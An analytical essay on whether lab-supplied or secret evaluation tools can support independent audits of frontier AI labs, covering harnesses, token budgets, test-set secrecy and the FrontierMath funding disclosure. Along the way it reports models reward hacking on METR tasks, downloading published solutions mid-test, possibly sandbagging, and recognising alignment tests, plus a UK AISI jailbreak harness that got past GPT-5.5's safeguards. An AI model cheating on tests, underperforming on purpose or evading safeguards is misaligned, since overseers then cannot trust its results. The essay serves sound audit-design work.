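# Can proprietary evaluation tools support independent audits of AI labs?

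## What an outside audit of an AI lab consists of, and who owns each part

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large general-purpose AI models. Before a lab releases a new model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publishes claims about the results and its safeguards. Organisations outside the lab, called outside evaluators, check some of these claims by testing the lab's models or reviewing what the lab says about them. These evaluators include nonprofits, companies and government bodies.

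These organisations often work with tools they do not own. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's suite of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the model, a second "railfree" version of it, access to the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's software for running it, and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's published account. The independence of such a result depends on which parts the lab supplied and how much they could have changed the result.

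There are two kinds of proprietary tools. A lab-supplied tool is test software, a set of questions, a grader, a metric or a computer that the audited company provides. Providing it could let the company shape the result. An evaluator-owned private tool is one that the outside evaluator or a third company keeps secret. The lab has much less influence over the result with this kind, but outsiders cannot see whether the test is any good.

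### Evaluation, verification and audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification determines whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the information or know that the company meets a standard.

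Evaluators mostly use "evaluation" more narrowly, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as a particular test or measurement. The narrow sense is more useful because it separates evaluations from audits. An evaluation produces a score for what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit produces an outside judgment on a claim, using scores as part of the evidence. METR's 2025 work on GPT-5 included both. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, though those answers were statements by the company under review.

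How far an auditor relies on such statements is what Brundage and colleagues grade in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system through an API (the interface through which programs send text to a model) and sees some internal information. It takes the company's word largely at face value and has no protection against deliberate concealment.
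- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews. It reruns some of the lab's own evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one in use. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.
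- AAL-3, high assurance, runs for years. The auditor has full access to models and training data, may examine any process or decision, and tracks computing power to find undisclosed training runs. Its payment comes from someone other than the lab. Most concealment should come to light, though not a scheme that compromises the monitoring itself.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, is continuous. It adds hardware that proves cryptographically what it is running, tamper-evident logs, several independently chosen audit teams and unannounced inspections. The conclusions should hold even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat.

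Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 was feasible within months and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. Most publicly reported outside testing is therefore at or below AAL-1, where auditors assume that the lab is cooperative and honest.

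### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a lab claims that its new model cannot break into a company's defended network without human help. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an AAL-1 audit could conclude about such a claim: in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion is much weaker than the lab's claim because of how the audit works.

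The evaluator first has to make the claim measurable. An evaluator should define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and settle the plan before testing starts, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union. Here that means deciding what kind of network the model will attack, how well defended the network is, and whether the model's safeguards are on. A refusal to attack shows that the safeguards work, but the model may still have the skill, so the evaluator also needs a version that does not refuse.

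Only the lab can provide the model version to be tested, and it has many, including snapshots from different points in training (checkpoints), versions with and without safeguards, and cheaper versions for heavy traffic. The evaluator sees only the model's output and cannot easily tell which version wrote it. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker or compressed models without notice when overloaded, and have updated models in the middle of a test. The international guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This catches accidental mismatches, but it would not catch a lab whose published scores came from the same weakened version. To detect that, the auditor needs something like the statistical model signatures that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2.

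The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic around the model that lets it work through a long task. It can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own coding-agent software.

The test set is the tasks and their answer key. Evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one portion and compute the final score on another that they have not looked at. The guidance's rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80 per cent of items for tuning and the rest for the final score. A holdout, by contrast, is a portion that the evaluator keeps from the developer to check whether contamination has inflated scores on the rest. Contamination means that questions or close variants reached the model before or during the test.

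The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance or the worst behaviour the model can produce. It takes time and tokens, the chunks of text that models process and labs charge for. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59 per cent, and OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at 100 million. Evaluators also have little calendar time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, two weeks for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5.

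A grader scores the attempts. In a hacking test, the grader can be a simple program that checks whether the model fetched a file planted on the target machine. For open-ended answers, it is often another AI model with a written marking scheme. Someone also has to decide how to treat reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. That decision can affect the result more than anything else in the test. METR reports results as a time horizon, which is the human completion time for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

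The evaluator keeps logs of the model's work and the grader's decisions. It also records the model version, provider, code version and settings, which are needed to interpret the logs later. It may also want the model's raw reasoning. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

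In the analysis, the evaluator uses the logs to reach a judgment. Suppose the model failed in all 50 independent attempts to break into the network. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 50 straight failures would be (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5 per cent for any p up to about 5.8 per cent. The evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates higher than that at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 5.8 per cent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting in. Judgments about risk also depend on facts that tests can't provide. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement partly because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture or training incentives. Brundage and colleagues note that METR's analysis drew on private statements from OpenAI about its expectations and plans.

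The last part of an audit is the report. A lab often has a redaction right, a contractual right to remove material before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said the public GPT-5 report left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of it affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but the list at least tells them what kinds of material are missing.

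| Part of the audit | Typical owner | What the owner could change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | Lab; sometimes a public standard | The wording or the threshold, once early results are known |
| Model version | Lab | Which checkpoint answers; compression; which safeguards are active |
| Harness | Evaluator, lab, or public if open source | Tools, memory and retries that raise or lower the score |
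| Test set and answer key | Evaluator, third company, lab or public | Choice and difficulty of items; errors in the key; who has seen the items |
| Elicitation budget | Lab for access dates, rate limits and free tokens; evaluator for staff time | How hard anyone really tried |
| Grader | Evaluator, often using a lab's or third company's model | The marking scheme; the grading model itself; what counts as cheating |
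| Computers | Lab for the model; evaluator or lab for the test environment | Whether someone records the questions or watches the test |
| Logs and reasoning | Evaluator for inputs and outputs; lab for raw reasoning | Missing runs; summaries in place of the full reasoning |
| Analysis | Evaluator | Which runs to drop, which statistic to report |
| Report | Evaluator, often with lab review | Omissions, softer wording, delay |

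An evaluator with enough money could build its own harness, questions and grader, but it would still need the lab to provide the model and its raw reasoning. Every audit of a closed model therefore depends partly on the lab.

### Independence, validity, reproducibility and secrecy

Arguments about proprietary tools tend to conflate four properties. Independence is about who can influence the judgment. Validity is about whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A test is reproducible if someone else can run it and get the same result, and its items are secret if the lab, or the public, has not seen them.

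An evaluator with no ties to the lab can still run an invalid test. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a biological-weapons test full of questions about pathogens, which may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. A lab's own team knows the model better and might write a more valid test, but the result would not be independent.

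Public benchmarks are highly reproducible because anyone can download them, though if the questions were in a model's training data, everyone who runs the benchmark gets the same inflated score. Secrecy alone guarantees little, because a lab can write its own questions, show them to nobody and announce a score. An outside evaluator's private test set may be independent, valid and secret, but then nobody else can repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor with access to the unredacted report to be able to reproduce the key steps, but they exempt techniques unique to the first auditor, which would probably include private tools.

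### The case for proprietary tools and the case against

The best argument for secrecy is contamination. Once test questions are public, they end up in training data, and a high score no longer means much. Brundage and colleagues also want labs to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Some test content is also dangerous in itself. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous datasets and insights into how to get around safeguards.

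Another argument for using a lab's own tools is that labs know how to run their models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context during a long task. An evaluator who did not know this would have underestimated the model, and in a safety test underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

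The case against using a lab's own tests in an audit is that readers would have to trust the lab to learn whether it deserves trust. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* recounts a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected to the practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The problem can arise even when the lab acts in good faith. If an outside evaluator uses the lab's harness and the harness has a bug, the lab's results and the evaluator's will agree and both will be wrong.

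When the evaluator owns the tools, keeping them secret can make the audit less credible. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical to its credibility, especially while tests are not standardised. Owning the tools also doesn't protect an evaluator from capture, where an auditor's judgment bends toward the party it audits. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but labs have given it access and tokens. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid findings that would annoy the lab.

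These arguments support less than is sometimes claimed. Contamination and danger justify hiding the questions and answers, and perhaps marking schemes that give answers away, but not the rule for scoring cheating, the token budget or most of the harness. Contamination also matters less when a lab claims that a model *cannot* do something, because the lab then benefits from a low score and leaked questions would raise it. It matters more when the lab wants a high score, as in tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The lab's know-how is a reason to take its advice and run its harness alongside another one, but not to run its harness alone. Secret test items also need not belong to a private firm. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

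### What the labs say outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reasoned from results to conclusions. In what the Forum calls robustness assessment, they apply methods of their own choosing or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the lab with expertise or extra labor, which is useful but hardly a check on the lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly emphasizes confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them.

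Confirmation is designed to rely on the lab's own tests and documents, so using lab-supplied tools is a problem only when a reader mistakes a confirmation for an independent test. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it, and it excludes broader auditing from its report. Brundage and colleagues also see audits as a complement to internal work. The two sources differ mainly on access and on who counts as independent. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider. The Forum also says that sufficiently independent staff inside a company could do some open-ended assessments, but Brundage and colleagues think a company's internal auditors are not independent enough to give credible assurance on their own.

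The Forum says that exactly replicating a lab's tests requires a near-identical model and full documentation, including the prompts and scoring rules. It adds that replication may be infeasible where a test depends on company secrets or on infrastructure the lab cannot securely share.

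## The harness: the software that runs the model during a test

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To repair a program or break into a network, it needs a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, to carry out its commands and return the results. When OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness, the company being audited supplies part of the test software.

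### What happens during a long task

A run begins when the harness sends the model standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model replies with a command. The harness runs it on an isolated computer, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next step. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness; 7,000 in OpenCode, an open-source rival; and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On a set of hard programming tasks, one model took about 104 steps per task in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent.

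The conversation grows until it no longer fits in the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. mini-SWE-agent stops there. This ended 11 of 45 attempts when Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, though mostly on tasks the model also failed in the other harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode use compaction, which replaces the earlier steps with a shorter version. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI had the model write a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A good summary lets the model work far beyond its context window, but if the summary leaves out a password the model found early in an attack, the model has to find it again.

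Harnesses also differ in what they do when a step goes wrong. A long response can hit a length limit and break off. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when this happened. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. That probably explains much of why Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on a larger set of 445 tasks. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

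Some harnesses let the model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and counted the best. Scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. This feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, but it is much less realistic for exam questions.

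The harness also enforces the token budget, and raising that budget produced UK AISI's gain of up to 59 per cent on simulated network attacks. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability on 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with the same reliability on 50 million.

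More budget doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets typical of published tests with larger ones and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
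| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A single score doesn't show whether a model would have scored higher with a larger budget, so UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets.

### How much the choice of harness matters

Published estimates of how much the harness affects a model's score vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some large differences from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. On a shortened version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another, and GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent. Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when it ran in a harness from its developer, xAI, instead of a public one.

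Liu and Han found much smaller effects on the same benchmark. They ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the result for a median of 13 per cent of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26 per cent. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart on average across four models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7 per cent of the variation in outcomes to the model, 0.3 per cent to the harness, and most of the rest to the tasks and chance. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

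Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well testers connected each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one. They also point out that almost all the large estimates come from single runs. Two well-built harnesses usually give similar scores, but a badly connected one can miss most of what a model can do.

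It is hard to predict which combinations of model and harness will perform poorly. OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score, but on the hard tasks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. It is also unclear whether stronger models are less affected by the choice of harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, found that they were under a lenient pass mark, but not when only full marks counted.

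Most of this evidence also comes from programming. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings from different harnesses agree, with 1 meaning full agreement. It reports 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results, and 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. The web-browsing figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.58.

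### Testing the case for Codex

An evaluator who doesn't use the lab's harness risks understating the model's abilities. Developers can train a model to work in one harness, and Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points in a different one. But using the lab's harness lets the lab choose the standing instructions, compaction method and retry rules, and poor choices would lower the score even if the lab made them in good faith. Popular harnesses go through more than two releases a day, so a lab may also unintentionally change the measurement from one week to the next unless the evaluator fixes a version.

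OpenAI makes this request because a stripped-down harness may lack features that the model needs, and because users are likely to rely on Codex. Its main evidence for missing features is that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction. That is a good reason to use compaction, but evaluators can get it without Codex. McFadyen and colleagues used a version that comes with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework.

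Critics outside OpenAI have made a similar case. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR understates what models can do because it doesn't test them in Claude Code or Codex. A commenter points out that METR had tested both, and the post also wrongly describes Inspect as METR's proprietary harness.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports the results of those tests. METR ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. METR then resampled the results many times to see how much chance could matter. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 per cent of the resamples. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simplest harness in 50.7 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

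In the Codex runs, GPT-5 often finished by offering more help to a user who didn't exist, perhaps because people normally use Codex in conversation. METR cautioned that its adapted versions of both harnesses were rough, and that the related model GPT-5-Codex might work much better in Codex.

So there is little evidence that evaluators who skip Codex generally underestimate OpenAI's models, although it may happen on very long tasks or with newer models. The request is still reasonable as a minimum, because a second harness adds information and people use these models in Codex. The request would become a problem if an evaluator with two weeks of access had time only for Codex.

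### Which claims need which harness

If a lab claims that its model can't break into a defended network, the evaluator should use the strongest harness that a capable attacker could plausibly build, because any weakness in the harness makes the claim look more believable. OpenAI agrees, and asks evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which matters because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty is still dangerous if twenty attempts are cheap.

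Testing a claim that a new model is no better at hacking than the last one requires a fair comparison. OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. METR measures time horizons in roughly this way. But if the shared token budget is small, the comparison can hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, UK AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Comparing the models at several budgets would reveal this.

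To test safeguards, an evaluator needs the harness an attacker would use. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak, a pattern of text that gets past a model's safeguards. They used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the jailbreak throughout a long interaction. The jailbreak worked across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied, a result the experts would have missed with a fixed public harness.

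OpenAI does not settle which harness suits claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose and, in 52 per cent of samples, found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The lab's real harness probably makes such a test harder to recognise. A lab-supplied harness may be the best available for claims about tendencies, provided that the evaluator writes the scenarios.

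### Why published scores are hard to compare

Labs often change their own setups from one model to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post, traces the changes for SWE-bench Verified. Its author also wrote OpenAI's announcement that it would stop using the benchmark.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then averaged 5 runs for Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four runs where it gave details. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3 and seems to have used all the tasks. According to the post, only two of the models in a table Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 had comparable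 scores.

Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, but leaving out tasks can shift it. A model that solves 80 per cent of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76.3 and 80.9 per cent on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That range is wide enough to reverse the order of two close competitors. Changes to tools and reasoning could shift a score by more, and readers can't correct for them.

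Internet access is another setting that can change what a score means. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the models downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

The post attributes some of the inconsistency to the chaos before a launch and doesn't accuse the labs of manipulation. In an audit, this inconsistency means that an outside evaluator can't check its own result against a lab's published score unless the lab also discloses the setup.

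### What open code settles

If the harness is open source, outsiders can look for bugs, see the default settings and repeat the test. They still need to know which version of the harness and which settings the evaluator used. They can't see what happens on the lab's side, such as which model version answers. How much else the lab controls depends on who maintains the code.

Inspect is the clearest case of a tool outside the labs' control. UK AISI develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and AISI's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations. Evaluators can run different harnesses in Inspect, including commercial ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own simple harness for its *SWE-bench Verified* results and also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex run through Inspect. Apollo Research replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month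 trial, partly to avoid duplicating work, according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

METR also moved to Inspect, from a framework it had built itself called Vivaria. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. On METR's newer set of tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Readers can therefore see roughly how much of a change in METR's estimates came from the software. Judging by the post, the labs have published nothing as useful about their changes to SWE-bench setups.

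METR has since released *Hawk*, its own software for running Inspect on a large scale. Hawk sets up isolated computers in the cloud, runs the evaluations and stores the logs. Hawk's users include at least one government unit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). With Inspect and Hawk, another evaluator can copy most of METR's setup without asking a lab for software.

Anthropic developed Petri in-house and released it in October 2025 to test models for tendencies such as deception. One AI model, called the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model being tested, and another, called the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed development to Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is now a joint project with UK AISI's red team.

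After the handover, Anthropic no longer controls future changes to Petri, but the handover doesn't undo its researchers' design choices. Users also still need to choose AI models as auditor and judge, which often means relying on a lab. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the tested model inside Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI to make the scenario more realistic. The lab's harness then controls the standing instructions and tools, which the auditor model controls in an ordinary Petri test.

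Promptfoo has gone in the opposite direction. It was an independent company that made open-source software for finding security and safety problems in AI applications. OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that the software would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers.

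An open licence helps here because an auditor can keep using an old copy or check what changed in a new one. But under OpenAI's ownership, the people who choose the tool's attacks would work for a company it may test. An auditor who runs the latest Promptfoo on an OpenAI model would be using a lab-supplied tool, even if the code had barely changed. Audit reports should therefore name each tool's owner at the time of the test.

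Labs can also run their internal safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that they tested for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

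This arrangement stops a lab from grading itself with its own tools. But it isn't an independent audit, because the companies were competitors testing each other. That could make them harsher or more restrained, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Tests that a lab developed on its own models may also work poorly on another lab's models.

### Running two harnesses side by side

An auditor can avoid much of the dilemma by running both the lab's harness and an independent one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends doing this and publishing both scores. The extra computing cost is usually modest. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit. At that price, a second harness would add about $5,000 to a test with five attempts at each of 100 tasks, which is little compared with the price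 of even a limited audit. The staff time needed to connect the second harness and fix its bugs would probably cost more than the tokens.

Both harnesses should run the same model version on the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring. The version matters because an update can change the result. UK AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before.

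Each harness should also run at least twice, as Liu and Han recommend, to show how much the score varies by chance. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over two runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. The number of tasks limits how small a difference an auditor can detect. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han could expect to detect a gap of about 5 points four times out of five. With 45 tasks, they would miss a gap of 13 points about half the time. UK AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 71, so a comparison on a set of that size would reveal only large differences.

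If the gap is clearly larger than the difference between repeated runs, the auditor should read the records of tasks where the harnesses produced different results and check for bugs and cheating. METR, for example, found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave the model a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which spoiled 13 attempts.

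If the model still scores higher in the lab's harness, the independent harness probably lacked something the model needed, and the auditor should find out what. If the model scores higher in the independent harness, the lab's setup is probably limiting the model's performance, and any score the lab published with it is probably too low. In both cases, the auditor should use the higher score to check a claim that the model can't do something, since an attacker could choose either harness. To check a claim that the model refuses harmful requests, the auditor should use the harness in which it refused least. To compare models from different labs, the auditor should use the scores from the shared harness.

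Two similar scores make it less likely that the lab's harness distorted the result, but both harnesses could still be too weak. The auditor can check for this by raising the budget in both. If either score keeps rising, the auditor hasn't yet found the limit of what the model can do.

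## The test questions: who owns them and who has seen them

Running two harnesses can expose a fault in the software, but both put the same questions to the model. If those questions were in the model's training data, or if the answer key is wrong, a second harness won't reveal it. An evaluator therefore also needs to know who wrote the questions, who owns them and who has read them.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

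Public questions end up in the web text that developers collect for training. A model with internet access can also look up answers during a test, as Liu and Han's models did.

Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem. Its makers are the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only when it could search the web. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that reviewers then checked these by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. It also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, since a model that can has probably seen the task.

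The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't look for mistakes, as they can in a public test. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bounty programme for error reports until March 2025 and removed the errors that the public had correctly flagged. Reviewers of Omni-MATH, a public set of 4,428 competition problems, edited 647 of them, partly to make them clear enough for automatic marking.

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is almost entirely secret. An outside reader found a meaningless formula in one of the few published samples, and the problem's author corrected it. Errors in the unpublished problems took much longer to correct. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version in June, nineteen months after announcing the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier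 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, in total 42 per cent of the original set.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but all scored higher. The errors in the old version had therefore made scores too low but had mostly not affected comparisons between models. This matters for an audit because, if a lab claims that its model can't do something, a faulty answer key makes the claim look better supported than it is.

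Secrecy can also hide a biased choice of questions. An owner could pick problems that suit one company's model, and nobody else could tell. A cryptographic commitment can prove that the owner didn't change the questions later, but it doesn't establish whether they were fair or correct.

Some tests avoid the trade-off because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. The problems are public, and a computer can check any proof a model produces. No answer key existed to leak when the test came out, though later models may train on published proofs. Few safety tests can work this way, because they rarely have answers that are both unknown and easy to check.

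### FrontierMath: a secret test that belonged to a lab

Over 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which Epoch announced in November 2024. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editing tools, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many contributors and readers assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

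On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and said that it had scored over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. No other model had reached 2 per cent. The public learned that OpenAI was involved in the benchmark when Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. The acknowledgement didn't mention that OpenAI had access to the problems. Many contributors still didn't know about the arrangement when the LessWrong post drew attention to it in January 2025.

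Epoch AI then published its own account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned 50-problem holdout. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

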